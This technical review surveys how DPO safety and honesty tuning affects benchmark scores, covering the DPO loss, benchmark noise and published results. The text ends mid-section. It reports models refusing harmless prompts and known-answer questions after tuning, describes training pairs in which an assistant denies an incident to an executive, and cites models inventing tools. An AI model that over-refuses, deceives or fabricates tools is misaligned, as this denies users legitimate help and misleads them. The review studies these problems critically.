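# Capability loss after Direct Preference Optimization, and supervised loss terms that limit it

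## Direct Preference Optimization and how a capability loss is measured

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can already write and follow instructions, to change how it behaves. Common goals include getting the model to refuse harmful requests and to admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer.

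Scores on unrelated tests sometimes fall after DPO. For example, a model tuned on several thousand pairs about harmful requests can score lower in mathematics than it did before, even though none of the pairs contains any arithmetic. The effect varies between models. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 10,000 safety pairs, in which the better answer was a refusal and the worse one an unsafe reply. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 71.07% to 66.21%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 73.50% to 73.43%. Explaining that difference requires knowing what DPO changes inside a model and how reliable the scores are.

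### The training data and the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms, which are the sums of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of about −22. Training a model on text raises or lowers the log-probability of that text.

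DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses and so raises their log-probability. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark which they prefer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form a preference pair. A frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, serves as a fixed comparison during training. In the paper's recipe, developers who use someone else's pairs and have no matching SFT model make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

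The loss itself comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores without moving far from the reference model. The best possible outcome of that training has a known formula: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. It then gives the reward of a response as β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the standard statistical model of preferences (the Bradley–Terry model), the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The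 prompt term cancels, and with it the need for a reward model. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the chosen response, *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected response and 𝒟 the set of preference pairs. 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the change in the log-probability of *y*<sub>*i*</sub> from π<sub>ref</sub> to π<sub>θ</sub>, where *i* is w or l. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the quantity inside it is the margin. Beta (β) multiplies the log-probability changes, so with a larger beta, a smaller change in the model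 gives the same loss.

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. With beta at 0.5, a gap of 4 would give the same margin. Each pair also influences training less as its margin grows. The weight on its gradient is 0.5 at the start and only 0.12 at a margin of 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely orders correctly.

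The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 25, the loss would be the same 0.13. The chosen response can therefore become less likely while the loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss also has no term for arithmetic or anything else outside the pairs, so any change in the model's mathematical ability is a side effect that a developer can detect only by testing.

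### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on such side effects comes from four public tests.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human writers produce 8,500 of them for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and judged that a bright middle-school student could solve every one. The score is the share of problems with a correct final number, regardless of the working. The harder MATH dataset, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Its answers may be fractions or longer expressions, and a program puts each answer into a standard form before checking for an exact match. The test sets contain 1,319 problems for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH, according to *Skywork-Math* (2024).

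MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Evaluators either have the model write a reply and search it for an answer letter, or check which letter the model gives the highest probability without having it write anything. The choice matters later in this report because a model can decline to write an answer but still give each letter some probability.

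IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction. A plain text comparison can reject a correct response, for example when a model told to end an email with a certain postscript writes the right words in bold. They therefore report both a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips bold marks or drops the first or last line. The loose score can accept a wrong response, since dropping a line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit. For GPT-4, the two scores differed by about two and a half points.

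### Which checkpoint to compare with

The idea that making a model behave well might reduce its capabilities is older than DPO. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) described this possible loss as a "tax" and tested for it by prompting models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt made smaller models worse at writing code, but it made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it.

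Alignment tax has since become the general name for the capability a model loses when it is trained to behave as intended. Sun and colleagues define it as the model's score on a set of general tests before alignment minus its score after. Researchers must choose which checkpoint (saved version) counts as "before". It could be the base model, which has only learned to predict text; the SFT model; or a released instruct model that has already been through one company's full tuning programme.

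In the same experiments, the capability loss measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IFEval depends heavily on which model is the baseline. The released instruct model scored 67.28, compared with 57.12 after SFT on refusals and 43.25 after SFT followed by DPO. Safety training therefore lowered the score by 24 points, 10 from SFT and 14 from DPO. Compared with a base model, which has had no instruction training, the final checkpoint might even look like an improvement. A paper that reports only 67.28 and 43.25 under the heading "DPO" wrongly attributes the SFT loss to DPO.

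To judge DPO itself, it is sensible to compare the tuned model with the checkpoint just before DPO, which is normally the reference model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting this way, as the reference model's average score over a set of general benchmarks minus the tuned model's average. A gain in one subject can hide a loss in another when scores are averaged, so the term capability regression is best kept for a drop on a single benchmark, larger than measurement noise, between the checkpoints before and after preference tuning.

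### How large the noise is

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for questions marked right or wrong as √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share correct and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a model that solves 80% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or 1.1 percentage points. For a model that scores 65% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, it is 0.4 percentage points.

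Both checkpoints answer the same questions and mostly solve the same ones, so the errors in their scores aren't independent. If they were, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points on GSM8K, and a drop would need to exceed about 3 points to rule out chance with 95% confidence. Problems that both checkpoints solve or both miss don't show which is better, so an evaluator can look only at the problems that one solves and the other misses.

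In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea by adapting one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If nothing has really changed, flips from right to wrong should be about as common as flips from wrong to right. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 132 GSM8K problems, a tenth of the total, and the later one's score falls by 2 points because 79 answers flipped from right to wrong and 53 from wrong to right. If the two scores are treated as independent, they are only 1.3 standard errors apart, which is unremarkable. But if both kinds of flip were equally likely, 79 or more of the 132 would be losses only about 1.5% of the time, so a small loss looks probable.

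The table applies both methods to the four benchmarks. The last column assumes that a tenth of the answers flip, which Kübler and colleagues describe as typical of models altered to run faster. Preference training can flip more answers, and the advantage shrinks as more flip.

| Benchmark | Test items | Assumed score | Standard error (points) | Smallest clear difference, scores treated as independent | Smallest clear difference, question by question |
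|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 50% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| IFEval | 541 | 65% | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Evaluators can reduce this error further by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In a worked example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reduces the error from 4 points to 1 or 2 by combining pairing with averaging.

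Every MMLU score that Sun and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/14 of a point, which strongly suggests that they sampled 1,400 questions. If so, for the two models from the opening, Qwen's fall of 0.07 points amounts to one question and Llama's fall to 68. Llama's fall is then 2.8 standard errors even by the cruder method, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Results that show no loss need the same scrutiny. On GSM8K, two identical scores are still consistent with a true loss of about 1.7 points, so "no significant difference" on that benchmark is weak evidence of no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two safeguards that also work well here. The first is to set in advance the largest change that would count as none, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that bound. The second is a null test, in which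 the evaluator runs the same model twice and compares the scores, which often differ. Kübler and colleagues note that hardware, software and even the batch in which a request runs can alter a model's output at a sampling temperature of zero, and they cite work that found deviations of up to 9% for reasoning models from this cause alone.

None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. The error bars apply to one checkpoint, and a second DPO run with a different random seed yields another checkpoint with its own score.

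Few papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% did so. Readers of the DPO literature will mostly have to calculate error bars themselves.

### Lower scores without lost skill

A drop in a math score can be far too large to be due to chance and still be weak evidence that the model has become worse at math. A program has to find the final number in each written answer, and preference training changes how models write, so the program may miss correct answers.

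*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolated the effect of answer extraction by scoring one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs under three rules. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%. Requiring a number after the marker "####", which GSM8K's own solutions use, gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%. Because the outputs were the same, the 36-point spread comes entirely from the extraction rules. *Skywork-Math* found that scores on MATH, whose answers are more complicated, also differ by up to 5% between evaluation programs.

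Scoring bias can distort a comparison between two checkpoints if it changes with the model, whereas a constant bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *vSkipper* (2026) describes a checkpoint that wrote a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, offers two ways to read GSM8K answers. The flexible method takes the last number, so it read 95 as the answer and scored the checkpoint 5.5 points below the original model. The strict method requires the answer marker followed by a number and nothing else. The original model broke that format on a fifth of the problems, so the strict method scored the checkpoint 5.3 points above it. The same problem could affect anyone who trains a model to state its confidence, which is an obvious thing to do in honesty tuning.

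Either rule can give a misleading score when used alone. In *zip2zip++* (2026), the small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% by the strict rule and 75% by the flexible one. A larger model in the same study often solved the problem, failed to stop, and went on to an unrelated one, which lowered its flexible score to 49%, compared with 66% by the strict rule. Both papers fixed this by using the marked answer where there is one and the last number where there isn't, for every model. An evaluator should also report the share of answers that the program could not read. This share is usually tiny, and most models in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) stay under 3% on MMLU, but one with 1.7 billion parameters gave 94.1% unreadable replies, so its score barely measures its knowledge.

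Whether a format failure counts as a real loss depends on how the model is used. If another program has to read the answer, a missing marker causes a failure just as a wrong sum does. IFEval also tests directly whether a model follows format instructions. But a lower GSM8K score doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at arithmetic, since format failures can also lower the score.

Changes in response length are harder to interpret, because models do arithmetic partly by writing it out. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the final answer with no intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Preference pairs that favour brief replies could unintentionally train a model to skip some of these steps. The model may still be able to solve the problems by writing out the steps, but no longer do so by default. To check for this, one can compare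 response lengths before and after tuning, then rerun both checkpoints with an explicit request to work step by step. If the tuned model's score recovers, that suggests a changed habit rather than a lost ability. Longer responses can also lower the score, because evaluators cap the number of tokens and count a solution cut off before its last line as wrong.

A model trained on thousands of refusals may start to decline harmless questions, or to say that it is unsure of an answer it would previously have got right. GSM8K scores both as zero, the same as a mistake. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. Its test suite uses GSM8K to measure what a model can do when prompted well, by its accuracy; what it does by default, by how often it refuses these harmless problems; and how reliably it follows a required format, by the share of replies that fit a fixed template.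 *CapTrack* reports changes as percentages of the released instruct model's score, so a 5% fall from a score of 80 means 4 points. On one model of 80 billion parameters trained on legal data, knowledge and instruction-following scores barely moved while accuracy in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only MMLU and IFEval would have missed that fall.

If a script marks few enough answers wrong, a person can check them all by hand. *GEMS* (2026) did this for GSM8K and sorted the marked failures into correct answers that the script had missed, responses cut off at the token limit, and real miscalculations. It corrected the score only for the first group. A developer comparing two checkpoints has to check both this way, since correcting only one checkpoint's score would bias the comparison.

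A drop in score that remains after these checks is more likely to reflect lost skill, though the skill may still be suppressed rather than gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests adding a few worked examples to the prompt and seeing whether the score returns. This is a reasonable test if the earlier checkpoint gets the same examples, since worked examples raise most models' scores anyway. Dropping refusals and unreadable replies and scoring only the rest can also mislead. If the tuned model mostly declines the hard problems, its accuracy on the remainder will overstate its ability. Counting only the problems that both checkpoints answered in full avoids this, but leaves a smaller sample and wider error bars.

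## Changes in mathematics and knowledge scores after safety tuning

Published results for DPO on safety pairs range from a loss of about five points on MMLU to a gain of about four on GSM8K, excluding one doubtful figure. Most changes are smaller than these. The models tested have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to those.

### Runs with little or no loss

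*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result without a drop in scores. The researchers wanted to let developers train on less data by choosing a small but varied subset of safety pairs. They selected 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs in five public datasets and ran DPO on two released instruct models, Google's Gemma-3-1B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Training updated every weight, with beta at 0.1, three passes over the data and a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 5×10⁻⁶. On MMLU, the 1B model went from 40.65% to 40.68% and the 3B model from 60.71% to 60.80%.

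Those figures weight each subject equally. If each question is weighted equally instead, the changes are +0.08 and −0.05 points. MMLU is long enough that a true loss of much more than a point would probably show up in the scores. The training did change the models' behaviour, raising the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that the 3B model resisted from 75% to 97% on average across four tests. Training on more data didn't cause a loss either. After DPO on all 259,000 pairs, the two models scored 40.88% and 61.03%.

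DPO on safety pairs has even raised GSM8K scores. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used DPO as a baseline for its own method, reinforcement learning with a rubric of 167 questions. Both started from an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. The DPO pairs covered 1,600 harmful prompts, with the chosen responses from Meta's instruct model and the rejected ones from the uncensored model. The reinforcement learning method raised the GSM8K score by 4.09 points over the uncensored model's. DPO came within 0.15 points of that when trained for 800 steps of 4 pairs each, and gained about 2 points when trained for 100 steps of 16 pairs each.

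Chance doesn't readily explain a gain of 4 points, though a gain of 2 is borderline. The model may have been recovering skill it lost when its refusals were removed, since that takes extra fine-tuning, which can do damage. The chosen responses for DPO all came from the instruct model, so training on them probably pulled the uncensored model back towards it. The paper reports only changes in GSM8K score for these runs, so readers can't check how far the uncensored model had fallen behind.

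A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because it starts from ordinary instruct models. Dineen and colleagues trained three of these on a mix of safety data with offset DPO, a variant that requires a larger margin when one response is much better than the other. GSM8K scores rose from 64.22% to 66.26% for a 3B Llama model and from 76.42% to 76.72% for an 8B one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the 3B model solved six more problems after training and the 8B model solved five more, differences well within the noise.

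Only the smallest model, a Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse on GSM8K, falling from 32.37% to 29.42%. The paper labels its error margins as 95% confidence intervals, but they match one standard error, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. The 2.95-point drop would be statistically significant in a question-by-question comparison if fewer than about 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but a model that gets two-thirds of the problems wrong could plausibly change more than that.

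### Runs with a loss

Zhang and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its MMLU score did fall. They considered training all the weights of an 8B model impractical, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. At their chosen rank of 16, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

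The untuned model scored 68.99%. Zhang and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the training pairs, and all six resulting models scored lower. Four lost 0.8 to 1.0 points, including those trained with random choice and the paper's own method, and the other two lost 0.5. When every question counts equally, the losses range from 0.7 to 1.6 points. All of these exceed 0.5 points, the smallest loss a question-by-question comparison could detect if a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong. But the six models share one baseline, so if that score happened to be slightly high, all six losses would look too large.

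The paper calls the drop "a shared LoRA-DPO artifact". This is possible but untested, because the 8B run changed both the model size and the training method. Full training at 8B, or LoRA at 3B, would separate their effects. Developers often pair LoRA with a higher learning rate, which might offset the smaller disturbance expected from training so few parameters.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found somewhat larger losses. They ran SFT on base models using 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on safety pairs. Compared with the SFT models, MMLU scores fell by 2.3 points for Llama-2-7B, 1.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

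The paper's example of a drop is Mistral-7B, which went from 48.32% to 41.45% after DPO. The second score is probably a copying error, because both it and its standard deviation, 12.55%, match the Llama-2-7B entries to the second decimal.

Answer format may account for some of the other losses. SFT on 20,000 general instructions alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 38.71% to 58.55%. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have taught the model that much law and medicine. More likely, the base model already contained much of this knowledge but often did not answer in a form that the scoring accepted. If format affects scores that strongly before DPO, it could also affect them afterwards.

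Hu and colleagues proposed a variant of DPO that scores a response's written reasoning separately from its final answer. It gives more weight to whichever part differs more in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected responses. After they applied it to SFT models whose training data included written reasoning, MMLU scores rose by 1.1 points for Llama-2-7B, fell by 0.7 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and fell by about 3 for Llama-3.2-3B.

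The largest well-supported loss on MMLU is still the 4.9 points that Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reasoning models have shown much larger losses, often called a "safety tax", but these come mostly from supervised safety tuning, so they are not evidence about DPO. For example, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after SFT on short refusals.

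The table collects the results. For Zhang and colleagues, it shows the paper's own selection method and the average over subjects.

| Study | Model | Training | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | Full, 30,000 pairs, beta 0.1 | MMLU | 40.65 | 40.68 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Full, 30,000 pairs, beta 0.1 | MMLU | 60.71 | 60.80 | +0.1 |
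| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, 30,000 pairs | MMLU | 68.99 | 68.07 | −0.9 |
| Dineen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 1,600 pairs, 100 steps | GSM8K | – | – | about +2 |
| Dineen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 1,600 pairs, 800 steps | GSM8K | – | – | about +4 |
| Dineen and colleagues | Qwen, 0.5B | Offset DPO | GSM8K | 32.37 | 29.42 | −3.0 |
| Dineen and colleagues | Llama, 3B | Offset DPO | GSM8K | 64.22 | 66.26 | +2.0 |
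| Dineen and colleagues | Llama, 8B | Offset DPO | GSM8K | 76.42 | 76.72 | +0.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | DPO after SFT | MMLU | 43.77 | 41.45 | −2.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | DPO after SFT | MMLU | 52.02 | 50.64 | −1.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after SFT | MMLU | 60.50 | 57.98 | −2.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | DPO after SFT | MMLU | 48.32 | 41.45 (doubtful) | −6.9 |
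| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Weighted DPO after SFT with reasoning | MMLU | 44.14 | 45.23 | +1.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Weighted DPO after SFT with reasoning | MMLU | 51.57 | 48.52 | −3.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted DPO after SFT with reasoning | MMLU | 58.93 | 58.27 | −0.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Weighted DPO after SFT with reasoning | MMLU | 55.39 | 54.70 | −0.7 |
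| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10,000 pairs | MMLU | 71.07 | 66.21 | −4.9 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10,000 pairs | MMLU | 73.50 | 73.43 | −0.1 |

### Why some runs lose capability

Within a single study, the learning rate has the clearest effect. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with their weighted method at five different rates. The SFT model they started from scored 51.57% on MMLU, and 7.6% of attacks on it succeeded. The two lowest rates changed little. At 5×10⁻⁷, attack success fell to 1.9%, and MMLU fell by less than a point, to 50.68%. Doubling the rate to 10⁻⁶ lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points, to 0.6%, and MMLU by about two more points, to 48.52%. At 5×10⁻⁶, MMLU fell to 26.09%, barely better than guessing among four options, and attack success rose back to 6.9%.

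However, the learning rate predicts capability loss poorly across studies. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate of 5×10⁻⁶ on the instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B and saw no capability loss. Their data, loss function and starting checkpoint were all different, and any of these could determine how much a given rate changes a model.

The choice of preference pairs also affects MMLU scores. In their main runs, Hu and colleagues built the pairs from each model's own responses. When they instead trained three of the models on pairs written by Llama-2-7B, MMLU scores were 1.0 to 2.1 points higher, and two of the three models scored slightly above their SFT starting points. Attacks on these models also succeeded more often, at 1.7% to 3.1% compared with 0.6% to 0.9%. Both differences may arise because the Llama-2-7B pairs changed the models less.

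In the LoRA runs in *DOG-DPO*, larger safety gains did not always come with larger capability losses. The two selection methods with the smallest MMLU losses produced the tuned models that were least and most resistant to attack. On one set of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 21% of the time against the least resistant model and never against the most resistant one. The most resistant model also refused 39% of harmless prompts from the same collection, a serious fault that did not show up in its MMLU score.

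Differences of about a point are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues ran their method on Llama-3.2-3B with four values of a scaling factor, and MMLU scores ranged from 48.09% to 49.43% with no steady trend. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Three of the research groups tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results can be roughly compared. Its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points in the experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues and by 0.9 in those by Zhang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues raised it from 63.27% to 65.29% with SFT on written reasoning followed by their weighted DPO. They also tested STAIR, a rival method that puts the same model through three rounds of SFT and DPO, and measured 71.34%. Since the starting model is the same, these differences must come from the training or the scoring. Reasoning in writing before answering could raise MMLU scores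 by itself, so DPO may have lowered the score even in the two runs that gained overall.

The effect also depends on the model, since Llama and Qwen gave different results after training on identical pairs. Neither model size nor the number of pairs explains the pattern. Full DPO left scores about the same in a 1B and a 3B model, while scores for 8B models have fallen, held steady and risen. In one study 259,000 pairs did no measurable harm, while 10,000 did the most harm in another.

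The studies also differ in what they measured. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report MMLU but no arithmetic, while Dineen and colleagues report GSM8K but not MMLU. None of them tested MATH. It therefore remains unclear whether safety pairs harm mathematics more than knowledge. That is plausible, because a GSM8K answer usually depends on several successive correct steps, while an MMLU answer can be a single letter. None of the three studies protected other skills during DPO, either by adding mathematics data or by using a method such as the gradient projection that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²*.

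### "Utility" scores without mathematics or general knowledge

Safety papers often report a "utility" score to show that a model is still useful, but the name can mislead. In the main results of *DOG-DPO*, utility is the average of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which uses statements about minority groups to test whether it recognises hate speech. Safety training could easily improve both. For Llama-3.2-3B, this average rose from 52.5% to 57.6% while MMLU barely changed. Zhang and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as "safety-adjacent" and added MMLU as a separate check for that reason. Hu and colleagues use MMLU itself as their utility score, so the two papers' utility scores measure quite different abilities.

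A utility score of the first kind can rise while a model gets worse at mathematics. Dineen and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and ToxiGen on the 0.5B Qwen model whose GSM8K score fell by 3 points. When its scores were averaged in the same way, its utility rose by 1 point.

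## Changes in reasoning and accuracy after honesty tuning

A model that learns to admit ignorance has to stop answering some ordinary questions, including some it would have got right. A lower score after honesty tuning may therefore mean only that the model has become more careful. By contrast, a model can learn to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions without answering fewer mathematics problems.

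### How researchers build honesty pairs

To teach a model to admit ignorance, researchers have to find out what that model doesn't know, so they make the preference pairs separately for each model. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, did this for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it each question ten times. If at least seven answers were right, they counted the fact as known and used the correct answer as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. For all other questions, they used "I don't know" as the chosen response and the model's most confident wrong answer as the rejected one. The pairs about known facts are meant to stop the model from declining every question.

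Other pairs contrast a truthful answer with a deceptive one. Cundy and Gleave (2025) generated 65,000 such pairs in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In one, the assistant's instructions include a log entry about an app that recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response reports the incident and the other denies it. The prompt contains the facts, so the denial is not due to ignorance.

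Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so researchers have to score how accurate each one is. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt and checked them with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and compares each one with web search results. They scored each answer by its precision, the share of its claims that the search results support. In each preference pair, the chosen answer has the higher precision.

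### Why abstaining lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After honesty tuning, it declines 25 of the 100, 17 that it would have got wrong and 8 that it would have got right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| After tuning, declines mostly weak answers | 52 | 23 | 25 | 52% | 69% |
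| After tuning, declines at random | 45 | 30 | 25 | 45% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by 8 points even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. The answers it still gives are more reliable, because it mostly declines questions it would have answered wrongly. A fall in errors is weak evidence of honesty, because declining questions at random removes 10 errors (last row) without making the remaining answers more reliable.

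The tuned model in the middle row gives 17 fewer wrong answers but also 8 fewer right ones. Its users benefit overall if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. GSM8K and MMLU score a refusal as a mistake, so declining a question never raises a model's score, and lowers it whenever the model would have answered correctly.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

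Song and colleagues measured this trade-off on 3,000 test questions, 60% of them about facts the model knew. They ran SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO with the SFT model as the reference. They tested each model with two prompts. One contained only the image and the question, while the other told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure and gave two examples.

The table shows percentages of all test questions. The last column combines wrong answers with refusals of known facts; the paper's main results don't separate the two.

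| Model | Prompt invites refusal | Stage | Correct | Unknown facts declined | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | Original | 45.8 | 1.8 | 52.4 |
| 7B | No | After SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| 7B | No | After SFT and DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 42.6 |
| 7B | Yes | Original | 45.5 | 12.4 | 42.1 |
| 7B | Yes | After SFT | 27.6 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| 7B | Yes | After SFT and DPO | 45.3 | 17.8 | 36.9 |
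| 13B | Yes | Original | 49.6 | 19.8 | 30.6 |
| 13B | Yes | After SFT | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.7 |
| 13B | Yes | After SFT and DPO | 49.7 | 21.4 | 28.9 |

SFT caused the over-refusal. When the prompt invited refusal, the 13B model declined almost every question about an unknown fact, scoring 39.8 out of 40 points. But it correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about known facts, scoring at most 27.5 out of 60.

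DPO then reversed most of this. In these runs, the share of correct answers rose by 17 to 22 points from the SFT checkpoint. Refusals of unknown facts fell just as sharply, from 32.7% to 5.5% for the 7B model with the plain prompt. A developer who compared only the original and final models would see a modest gain in accuracy and miss two large changes that mostly cancelled out.

The composition of the pairs may explain the reversal. "I don't know" is the rejected response in about 60% of them and the chosen one in the other 40%. If the model can't tell the two groups apart well, training will make the phrase less likely overall. More pairs about unknown facts might preserve more refusals, though Song and colleagues didn't vary the proportion.

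In the paper's main result, CPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, raised the share of "truthful" responses from 57.9% to 67.3%. Truthful responses are correct answers plus refusals to answer questions about unknown facts. DPO reached 63.1% with the same model and prompt.

On questions unlike the training data, DPO also preserved the model's ability to answer correctly better than its tendency to decline questions it couldn't answer. Without further training, the 7B DPO model correctly answered 33.9% of the school science questions in ScienceQA, compared with 30.3% for the original model and 24.0% for the SFT model. On questions about photographs too poor to support an answer, the DPO model declined 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the original model and 95.6% for the SFT model.

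Song and colleagues also checked for over-refusal by measuring the probability the model assigned to the words "I don't know" before and after training with ORPO, a loss that combines supervised and preference terms. The average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown facts and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The model had therefore become more likely to decline questions it could answer, though the increase was smaller than for questions it couldn't.

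### Inventing tools and failing to use real ones

For a model that uses external tools, honesty includes admitting when it lacks the right one. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. They asked questions that only a particular tool could answer, but gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. The only honest response was to say that the tool was missing. Inventing a tool, using the wrong one or making up an answer counted as a hallucination.

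DPO started from ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. That training had raised the model's average reward on SynTool, a set of synthetic tool-use tasks, from 0.22 to 0.45. It had also raised the hallucination rate from 34.8% to 90.2% when no tool was available, and from 54.7% to 100% when the model was given an irrelevant tool.

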